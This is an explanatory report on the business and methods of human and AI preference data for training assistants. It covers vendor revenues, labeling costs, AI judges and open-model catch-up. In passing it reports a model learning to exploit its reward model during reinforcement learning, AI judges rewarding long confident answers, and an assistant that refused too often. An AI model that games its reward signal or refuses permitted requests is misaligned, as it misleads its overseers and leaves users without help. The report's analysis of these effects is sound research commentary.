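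Environments suit a newcomer better than comparisons in one respect. A set of comparisons becomes outdated as the model changes, while an environment can score whatever the current model does, so it provides on-policy feedback for any model. OpenAI reuses its website copies to train later models. But a task's difficulty has to fit the model. If the model always fails or always succeeds, every attempt earns the same score and the model learns nothing.

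Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 such tasks to train a large open Qwen model. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate test tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor reported this result in a guide to its own training work. Even if the figures are right, they come from a team that already knew how to train on its tasks.

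### How much do the vendors earn?

Most revenue figures for these companies come from leaked documents, founders' announcements or analysts' estimates. The best-supported one appears in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. According to financial documents that its reporters saw, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from developers of large AI models.

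*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the report, gives more of its details but wrongly describes the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At the higher margin, it would have kept about $200 million of the $614 million before paying its own staff and other expenses.

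Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave a much larger number that summer, an annualized $2 billion. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Mercor would have earned about $167 million in that month, compared with an average of about $102 million a month in the first half of the year. Both figures can be right for a company growing this fast, but Mercor had not earned $2 billion in any year. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor paid contractors more than $4 million a day. That would be almost $1.5 billion a year, which roughly fits the annualized revenue.

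Estimates for the other vendors disagree more. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) quotes a Bloomberg report that put Scale's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, but in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel believed its annual revenue rate was closer to $1 billion.

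| Vendor | Period | Gross revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Bloomberg, quoted by Zhu and Kang |
| Scale AI | 2024 | Over $1.4 billion | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Press reports cited in *Feeding the machine* |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion | Moreau, with no stated basis |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $361 million | Calculated from The Information's report |
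| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Documents seen by The Information |
| Handshake | 2026, annualized | Over $1 billion | TechCrunch, cited by Inc. Russia |
| Micro1 | 2026, annualized | $500 million | One TechCrunch source, cited by Inc. Russia |

These figures show that leading laboratories still spend heavily on human work, years after OpenAI published its method. Adding them up would give a misleading total, because they cover different periods and mix annual revenue with annualized rates.

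### Did labeling cost three times as much as computing?

To compare this spending with the cost of computing, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenues of major vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They then estimated the cost of running the computers that trained six leading models of that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The vendors' estimated revenues were about 3.1 times the estimated computing cost.

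The two totals cover different things, however. The vendors' revenue came from all their customers, including those training other models or running experiments. Some customers were not AI developers. Surge, for example, has worked for the US Air Force and Army, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). The computing total covers only the final training run of each model and leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centers, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge. If less than about a third of the vendors' revenue paid for data used in those six models, computing cost more than the data, even counting only the final training runs.

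Other omissions make labeling look cheaper than it is. Vendors' revenue excludes the wages of labelers whom labs employ directly, and Zhu and Kang quote the lower of the two figures for Scale. So the true ratio could be higher or lower than 3.1.

Their estimate that labeling costs rose by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024 is harder to accept. By the press figures, Scale and Surge alone took in almost $1.9 billion in 2024. Dividing that by 88 gives about $21 million for 2023, which is within the range of estimates for what Meta paid for the Llama 2 comparisons alone ($8 million to $25 million). Zhu and Kang explain that the result is largely driven by Mercor, which grew from almost nothing. The number may therefore be an average of the companies' growth rates, which would be a poor measure of growth in total spending.

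They also compared data and computing costs for two individual models. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimated $60,000 for 600 annotations and $360 for computing.

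Zhu and Kang point out that data would remain the larger cost even if their prices were ten times too high. But for MiniMax, the two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example, and the assumed price applies only to examples that people labeled. An example could cost much less if another model wrote the answer or the problem came with a known solution. The calculation estimates the cost of replacing the data with human work, and MiniMax may have paid only a fraction of that.

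### Why labelers' working conditions affect the data

Customers pay for careful human judgment, but how careful labelers can be depends on the time and pay the vendor allows. Workers in California have sued both Scale and Surge, alleging that the companies owe them wages and misclassified them as independent contractors rather than employees. This matters to customers too, because labelers have a reason to skim the instructions if the vendor doesn't pay them for time spent studying them.

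Time limits can have the same effect. In September 2025, the *Guardian* described people who rated answers from Google's AI models for a contractor called GlobalLogic. One said her limit had fallen within months from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Reading that much takes around three minutes, so the cut left her about 12 minutes for checking and rating instead of 27.

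Labelers under pressure can also ask a chatbot to do the work. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL had a small group of Mechanical Turk workers summarize medical abstracts. The researchers estimated from keystrokes and writing style that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. The share may be lower for comparisons, because workers who only choose between answers have less typing to avoid.

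A customer who relies on agreement rates could mistake this for an improvement. Suppose labelers are right 84% of the time and make mistakes independently, so that two of them agree on 73% of comparisons. Now a third of them start copying the choices of one chatbot, which is also right 84% of the time. Two randomly chosen labelers will both be copying in one case out of nine, and will then always agree. The overall agreement rate becomes:

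$$\tfrac{1}{9}\times 1 + \tfrac{8}{9}\times 0.73 \approx 0.76$$

Agreement has risen by three points although no labeler has become more accurate. The copied choices also share the chatbot's mistakes, so averaging them does less to cancel out errors. The customer would have paid for human preferences but received some from a chatbot it could have queried directly.

### Do vendors carry know-how between laboratories?

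A vendor with several customers learns what each one asks for and which work it rejects. Laboratories sometimes teach their vendors deliberately. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and gives some of them tips on building environments. They think Anthropic wants many competing suppliers so that prices will fall. A vendor's staff keep what they have learned even under an exclusive contract.

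Laboratories evidently want to keep their data requests private enough to give up a major supplier. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other key employees, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Kourabi and Patel write that several laboratories then mostly stopped buying from Scale so that Meta could not see which data they wanted most. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. None of this shows that Scale had passed any information on.

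Scale, in turn, sued Mercor over a former Scale employee who had joined Mercor, according to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*. Scale alleged that this person "stole more than 100 confidential documents" about its customer strategies and other private information. This is a competitor's allegation, and the documents may have been more useful for winning customers than for training models.

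Some labeling instructions have become public without any theft. OpenAI released the full InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered the document and offers it for download. *Business Insider* found in June 2025 that Scale had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in files that anyone with the link could open, including instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* lists two reports from July 2025, one in *Inc.* that Surge had left an internal safety document public, and one in *Business Insider* about a leaked list of websites that labelers could or could not use to improve Anthropic's chatbot.

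Such documents can save a competitor some trial and error by showing what a lab wanted and which problems it had noticed. They don't include the labelers' choices or the conversations in which researchers and labelers settled hard cases.

A much larger leak may have occurred at Mercor. On March 30, 2026, the hacker group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of its data, including source code, personal information and video interviews with experts. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the material was allegedly on sale for $1 million to any number of buyers. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at the time.

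Within days, Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, reportedly because it feared that the theft had exposed how laboratories develop their models. Meta had not resumed work by late July, according to 茄子. Kannegieter cautioned that it was unclear how much labeled data or information about methods the hackers had obtained. Mercor's internal investigation found only "very limited" effects on customer and contractor data, Outlook Business reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. A breach at a single vendor can put a lot at risk, but there is no public evidence that a competitor trained a better model because of this one.

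### What Chinese laboratories buy

Companies can also get access to American vendors' experience by becoming customers. *Forbes* reported on August 5, 2026, that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the number came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who passed on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes adds that the total covers labeling services in general and that *Forbes* gave no separate figure for environments.

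Individual vendors' known sales to Chinese customers account for only a small part of that sum. Chinese customers supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which is only $40 million a year even if Mercor's annualized revenue is $2 billion. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, gets at least $50 million from China. The remaining $410 million or so would have to come from Surge, Turing and other vendors. Surge may be large enough to account for much of it, but its Chinese revenue isn't public.

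Vendors sell some ready-made datasets to several customers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of the investigation, says that buyers get the vendors' methods along with the content and can skip months of development and testing. According to ChinaTalk, a vendor's know-how could reach other buyers even when an American laboratory has bought exclusive rights. The vendor can't resell the same replica of PowerPoint, for example, but it can build a similar one without repeating its earlier mistakes. Surge advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work."

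ChinaTalk published its own investigation on November 11 and named nine American vendors that work with Chinese laboratories. The strength of the evidence varies by company. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba.

The effect of these purchases is harder to establish. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They don't compare versions trained with and without the environments. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, so some of Kimi's improvement may have come from training on Claude's answers instead.

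The founders of Micro1 and Scale, which compete with Mercor, have criticized it over these sales, and Mercor's chief executive has denied helping Chinese customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor nevertheless plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

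Some buyers have decided to do more of the work themselves. According to bayesiansapien's summary of Lambert's post, the data available to Chinese laboratories is relatively poor, so they are often better off building data and environments in-house. Their researchers spend considerable time on this, and ByteDance and Alibaba are big enough to have their own labeling teams. OpenAI is also building an in-house team, with a private platform called Feather. Kourabi and Patel expect this to save OpenAI the margins that vendors charge, but a company can run such a team only if it knows what to ask labelers for.

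## Can AI judges replace human labelers?

A developer who can't afford human labelers can have a strong model compare answers instead. This is called AI feedback, and it changes only one step of RLHF. The model, called the judge, reads a prompt, two answers and some written criteria, then picks the better answer. The developer trains a reward model on the judge's choices or uses them directly for DPO. Developers also came to use such judges to test finished models, as Lambert notes, so the same judge can end up both supplying the preferences used to train a model and grading that model.

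### One comparison, asked twice

Take the moon-landing prompt again. The developer shows the judge the rocket answer as number 1 and the lunar-module answer as number 2, and asks which is better for a six-year-old. The judge's next word should be "1" or "2." If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to those words, its preference for the first answer is:

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

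The developer then swaps the answers and asks again. The numbers here are invented.

| Order | Preference for the first answer | Preference for the rocket answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket answer first | 80% | 80% |
| Lunar-module answer first | 55% | 45% |
| Average | | 62.5% |

This judge picked whichever answer came first, a tendency called position bias. Averaging the two results cancels this bias and leaves a weak preference for the rocket answer.

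*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) measured position bias in three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model by showing each pair of answers in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first answer, while the smaller two nearly always chose the second. A correction developed for one judge therefore may not work for another.

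A reward model can learn from the averaged preference $q$ directly. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is:

$$\text{loss} = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=q$. When $q$ is 62.5%, the two scores differ by only 0.51 at that point. If the developer had simply recorded the rocket answer as the winner, training would have kept pushing the scores apart.

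### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced AI feedback for assistants in December 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. It replaced those labels with a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful. When someone asked it how to hack into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers had it criticize its answer according to one of the principles and then rewrite it. In the new answer, the assistant warned that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy. After several rounds of revision, they fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers.

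The new model then wrote pairs of answers to many harmful prompts. A judge, usually a base model, compared the answers in each pair using one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

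Labelers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained with human harmlessness labels, and it almost never dodged a question. But the test favored it, because the researchers had told labelers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. The people whose older labels Anthropic used to train the other model never received that instruction. They had simply picked the less harmful reply, which rewarded evasive answers.

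AI feedback is also easier to update than human labels. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasiveness, its human labels became outdated, but a developer using an AI judge can rewrite a principle and relabel everything. When too much training made their model preachy, so that it told people they were "valid, valued, and cared for," Bai and colleagues reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

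They also had to limit the judge's confidence. When it reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of every choice, and the researchers got better results by keeping its preferences between 40% and 60%. In the loss above, a preference of 99% corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, while 60% corresponds to only 0.4. Practical details like this had made PPO hard to reproduce, though the researchers published this one.

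### Google's direct test

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels for the same answers, which the Anthropic study didn't do. They took public comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project and Anthropic's 2022 dataset, had the largest PaLM 2 label the same pairs, and trained the smallest PaLM 2 separately on each set of labels. People then judged the results.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
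|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Estimated cost per comparison of summaries | $0.06 | $0.67 |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the two summarizers equally often. Training on both sets of labels worked no better than training on the human labels alone.

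The cost estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices for the judge and a Google Cloud price list for the labelers. At six cents per comparison, using an AI judge for Meta's 1.4 million Llama 2 comparisons would have cost about $85,000. Meta paid at least $8 million, by the lowest estimate. Its conversations were longer than Reddit posts, so the judge would have cost more than $85,000, but still a small fraction of what Meta paid.

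The judge needed little instruction. When the prompt simply asked which summary was better, it agreed with the human choice 76.1% of the time. Adding definitions of a coherent, accurate and complete summary, and asking the judge to reason first, raised this to 78.0%. The definitions closely follow the ones OpenAI had published for its labelers, so outsiders could give a model part of OpenAI's written standard. OpenAI's labelers had learned the rest from worked examples, but examples did not help the judge with summaries, and including eight lowered its agreement to 69.8%.

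Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73 to 77% agreement that OpenAI had reported among people. That makes the judge look better than it was, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the labeler had been confident. (They counted ratings of 1, 2, 8 and 9 as confident. This supports the idea that the scale ran from one summary to the other, which would explain the pattern that puzzled Huang's team.)

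The human preference data in the experiment was also weaker than what a leading lab would use. The comparisons were old, other companies' models had written the answers, and Anthropic itself had found fault with its harmlessness data. The study shows that an AI judge can replace the labels in a public dataset, but it doesn't test a judge against well-trained labelers comparing fresh answers from the model in training.

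Lee and colleagues also tried judges that were no stronger than the model they were training. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but a summarizer trained on its labels beat the SFT model 68% of the time. In another experiment, the judge's score of 1 to 10 for each new answer replaced the reward model during training, so there were no comparisons to become outdated. For helpfulness, the same model served as the judge and the starting model, and the trained model beat it 66% of the time.

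### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Open projects soon had a public dataset built this way. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from public sources and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a family's style would not always go with good or bad answers.

GPT-4 scored the four answers to each prompt together, rating each answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of every score and had to give its reasons. The scores yielded 340,025 comparison pairs. A person who took ten minutes to grade four answers would have needed about 10,700 hours to do the same work.

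To check GPT-4 as a judge, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55 to 58% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 was as good as another student. This is weak evidence that it could replace the specialists a company can hire.

The researchers also trained a model with PPO on GPT-4's judgments and measured its win rate against other models, with both GPT-4 and people as judges. The table covers the pairs on which at least two of the three students agreed.

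| Test | GPT-4's verdict | People's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 mostly agreed. But the averages are close only because GPT-4's errors offset each other, with scores 11 points too low on one test and 15 points too high on another. Someone using GPT-4 to choose between two versions of a model could easily have picked the wrong one. GPT-4 also judged answers to coding, math and logic questions less accurately than the students, whose verdicts closely matched an expert's check.

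The Hugging Face team that saw no meaningful gains from six weeks of purchased comparisons used UltraFeedback to train Zephyr, released in October 2023. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they then paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three, chosen at random, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They paid for no human labels, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 processors.

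On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Meta's Llama 2-Chat scored 6.86. Llama 2-Chat had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Zephyr, and Meta had used more than a million human comparisons to train it. But Zephyr trailed it by about 8 points on knowledge questions and was weak at math and programming.

The comparisons improved Zephyr beyond what it had gained from copying answers. It scored 6.64 after fine-tuning on conversations alone. One pass of DPO on the comparisons raised the score to 7.00, while further fine-tuning on only the best UltraFeedback answers instead lowered it from 6.64 to 6.19.

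The size of the win over Meta is less certain, because GPT-4 both chose Zephyr's training answers and graded the test. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favors models distilled from it and long answers, even ones that may be wrong. On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also judges, Zephyr's answers were two and a half times as long as GPT-4's.

### Tülu 2 and Tülu 3

A month later, the Allen Institute for AI tried the Zephyr recipe on a much larger model. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) first made Tülu 2 by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 326,154 examples, many of them written by OpenAI's models. They left out the answers by Databricks employees because these had done poorly in earlier tests. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings, which took about seven days for the 70-billion-parameter model and again required no new human comparisons.

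That model's win rate on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, but its average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1, which GPT-4's verdicts alone would not have shown. Its knowledge score hardly changed. Its score for answering questions in other languages dropped from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because UltraFeedback is mostly in English.

*Tulu 3* (2024) acknowledges that Tülu 2 and Zephyr had done well in chat tests but lagged in math and in following precise instructions. For its preference data, the Allen Institute had the newer GPT-4o score answers on UltraFeedback's four qualities. This time some answers came from the model being trained, so the data was partly on-policy. The 8-billion-parameter model used about 270,000 pairs, none of them compared by human labelers.

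The team then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer instead of a person or an AI judge. For example, the program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution. This stage used about 30,000 prompts. The table shows the 8B model's scores after each stage.

| Test | SFT | DPO on AI comparisons | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
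| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |

Most of the improvement after SFT came from the AI comparisons, even on tests that a program can grade. The last stage might have added more if it had come first, since it would have had more errors to correct.

### Which comparisons still need a person?

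*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method, developed by researchers at the Allen Institute, that sends some comparisons to people and the rest to a model. The team collected more than 10,000 comparisons with both human and GPT-4 labels, trained reward models on many mixtures of the two, and tested them on RewardBench. They then fitted a simple statistical model to the results to predict how well a mixture would do from features of the comparisons sent to people, such as the length of the prompts and the similarity of the answers. This let them choose a promising mixture without training a reward model on every candidate.

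The mixture beat the fully human dataset when people labeled about 37% of the pairs, and the team reports that such mixtures also beat fully AI-labeled data. At Lee and colleagues' prices, labeling 10,000 comparisons would cost about $2,900 with this mixture, $6,700 with people alone and $600 with an AI judge alone.

Human labels helped most when a prompt raised a moderate safety concern or made moderately complex demands. Miranda suggests that simple comparisons don't need a person and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models. But these labelers came from a crowdsourcing site, and a lawyer might well do better than GPT-4 on a complicated contract.

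The result may not carry over to finished assistants, because a reward model with a higher RewardBench score often doesn't produce a better assistant. The method also saves money only after someone has paid for both human and AI labels to train the predictor.

### Why would leading laboratories still buy human preferences?

Academic studies mostly find AI feedback about as good as human feedback. Yet Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In 2024, Meta was paying people to compare answers for Llama 3, even though UltraFeedback, an AI-labeled preference dataset, was free to download.

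One explanation is that the judge has already learned from human labels. OpenAI paid labelers to shape GPT-4's behavior, and anyone who uses GPT-4 as a judge gets some of the benefit for a few cents. OpenAI can't get a better judge this way when its own model is the best available. A rival that wants to sell its model must also consider OpenAI's terms of service.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the judge in Google's test had never been trained with reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's was usually a base model. Models evidently learn a lot from ordinary text about which answers are better. Human labels may matter more for capturing the particular preferences of one company's users. GPT-4 predicted the choices of Meta's labelers less well than the reward model Meta had trained on those labelers' comparisons.

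The tests may also hide errors in AI feedback. If an AI judge favors long, confident answers, a model trained on its choices will write them, and the same judge will then rate that model highly. Human labelers' random mistakes partly cancel out, but a single judge applies the same bias to every comparison. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge the final answers, but their tasks were short summaries and ordinary conversation.

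Harder tasks expose another weakness. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and the judge recognizes it whenever it can solve the problem itself and otherwise guesses. If it can solve a share $a$ of the problems, it chooses correctly with probability:

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

If a judge compares two answers and guesses whenever it can't solve the problem itself, it is right 95% of the time when it can solve 90% of the problems, but only 60% of the time when it can solve 20%. It can do worse than guessing if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is judging, because it will then prefer the wrong answer that matches its own. The small PaLM 2 could improve summaries by a model of its own size because judging a summary is easier than writing one. Judging may not be easier for a difficult proof or legal question, and a laboratory training the strongest model has no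 stronger one to use as a judge.

Laboratories could also be overvaluing data they have already paid for. Outsiders can't tell, because no laboratory has published a test of its private human preference data against a good AI judge's labels on the same fresh answers.

### What recent recipes use

Developers of recent open models use both human and AI preferences, and rely on them less for tasks with checkable answers.

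DeepSeek's R1 paper, in the version published in September 2025, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek's own V3 model. V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. R1's first round of reinforcement learning used no preference rewards. The second used them only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit the reward model when trained with these rewards for longer.

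Alibaba still used human preferences for open-ended requests when training Qwen3, released in April 2025. It trained a reward model on them and used that model alongside fixed rules and an AI judge that compared answers with a reference solution. An earlier training stage, for reasoning, used only 3,995 problems with checkable answers and raised the largest model's score on a mathematics competition from 70.1 to 85.1.

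The Allen Institute built much of the preference data for Olmo 3 (November 2025) without a judge. The team paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumed that the larger model's answers were better. DPO on these pairs improved the model. The team then used reinforcement learning, with programs to check math, code and instruction following, and an AI judge to score ordinary chat.

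One of these recipes counts pairs, another training steps and another problems, so they can't be combined into a single estimate of how much preference data has declined. All of them still use it for qualities that a program can't check the way it can check a sum or run code, such as whether a condolence letter is tactful.

For such requests, developers increasingly give the judge a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek did this for general tasks in its V3.2 model, released in December 2025. Lambert describes these rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects without checkable answers. A model can draft the rubrics, but laboratories also pay vendors to have specialists write them.

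## What besides human feedback separated the leaders from their imitators?

In December 2023, Tülu 2 was almost level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, in a public ranking based on people's votes. The Allen Institute had trained it without buying any human comparisons, yet it ranked above Llama 2-Chat, which had the same base model and more than a million comparisons from paid labelers. Human feedback therefore can't be the only thing outsiders had been missing. The leading laboratories also had better base models, prompts from real users and more computing power, and OpenAI had released a product before its rivals.

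### How long did catching up take?

The ranking is Chatbot Arena, a website that LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, opened in the spring of 2023. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS turns the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of votes for model A is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

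This is the Bradley–Terry formula on the chess rating scale. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead about 76%.

The ratings below come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) and, for December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The tie in the last row is from The Decoder's *You can now test Mixtral 8x7b and Gemini Pro for free*. A dash means the source gives no rating for that version.

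| Assistant | Released | Base model | Main source of feedback | May 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | GPT-3 | Labelers | – | – |
| ChatGPT (rated as GPT-3.5 Turbo) | November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Labelers | 1143 | 1112 |
| Claude | March 2023 | Anthropic's own | Labelers and AI feedback | 1195 | – |
| Bard (rated as PaLM 2) | March 2023 | Google's LaMDA, then PaLM 2 | Labelers' ratings, for LaMDA | 1042 | – |
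| Vicuna-13B | March 2023 | LLaMA | Copied ChatGPT conversations | 1054 | – |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | July 2023 | Llama 2 | Labelers | – | 1069 |
| Tülu 2 70B | November 2023 | Llama 2 | GPT-4's judgments | – | 1105 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | December 2023 | Mixtral | Not published | – | Tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo |

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had a public assistant that voters preferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo after about a year. The length of the delay depends on the starting date. The open model Tülu 2 came out 22 months after the InstructGPT paper, 12 months after ChatGPT and only four months after Meta released the Llama 2 base model.

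The last interval suggests that outsiders were mainly waiting for a good base model. But Tülu 2 also relied on DPO, GPT-4 as a judge and the UltraFeedback dataset, all of which appeared in 2023, so the dates can't show which of them mattered most.

For part of this time, few groups were trying to reproduce RLHF. Lambert told Latent Space that earlier in 2023 people were still unsure whether RLHF would be important. He said that after the Llama 2 paper, any major company without an RLHF team was realizing it needed one.

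The ratings are comparable only within a column, because LMSYS changed how it calculated them and the set of competing models kept growing. Vicuna-13B's rating, 1083 in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), fell 29 points in the next two weeks, although the model had not changed. The 7-point gap between Tülu 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo means little, because with 2,922 votes, chance alone could move Tülu 2's rating by about 13 points either way.

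Ordinary visitors also ask few questions that would separate a strong model from a weaker one, and LMSYS warned that they often can't tell which answer to a hard question is better. They penalize a refusal more than a subtly wrong answer, which probably hurt Llama 2-Chat because it refused too often. In December it scored 24 points below Vicuna-33B, a model trained on copied conversations.

### Did outsiders lack a good enough base model?

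InstructGPT's base model was GPT-3, but ChatGPT's was GPT-3.5, which AIwire (2022) describes as a series of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it trained ChatGPT using the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection, and that the base model had finished training in early 2022. Anyone who applied the published recipe to a weaker base model would have got a weaker assistant.

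Outsiders had few capable open models to build on. Some were as large as GPT-3, but LLaMA was the first that many developers considered capable, and someone leaked its weights about a week after its release in February 2023.

One rough check is MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, because fine-tuning on conversations does little to raise a model's score on it. In an August 2023 table on Hugging Face (2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 70.0% of the questions correctly, Llama 2-Chat 63.0% and Vicuna-33B 59.2%. In the February 2024 version, Mixtral scored 70.6% and Yi-34B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 73.5%. Yi-34B-Chat was also within 10 points of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the Arena. So outsiders matched GPT-3.5 on knowledge around the same time as they matched it in the Arena votes.

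The Arena also shows how much post-training can do with a fixed base model. In May 2023, it included four versions of LLaMA-13B:

| Version of LLaMA-13B | Post-training data | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 854 |
| Alpaca | Instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model | 937 |
| Koala | Dialogues gathered from the web | 980 |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT conversations that users had shared | 1054 |

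Vicuna leads Alpaca by 117 points and trails GPT-3.5 Turbo by 89. For casual conversation, choosing better training data therefore raised the score by at least as much as Vicuna still needed to match OpenAI's model. This comparison overstates the benefit of post-training, because copies like these mostly picked up ChatGPT's style, which voters notice at once.

A group with a weak base model can also misjudge RLHF. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF made their small models worse on many standard tests but improved their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They warned that studying only small models could lead to mistaken conclusions. A university group with a 1-billion-parameter model might have applied RLHF correctly, seen the scores fall and given up.

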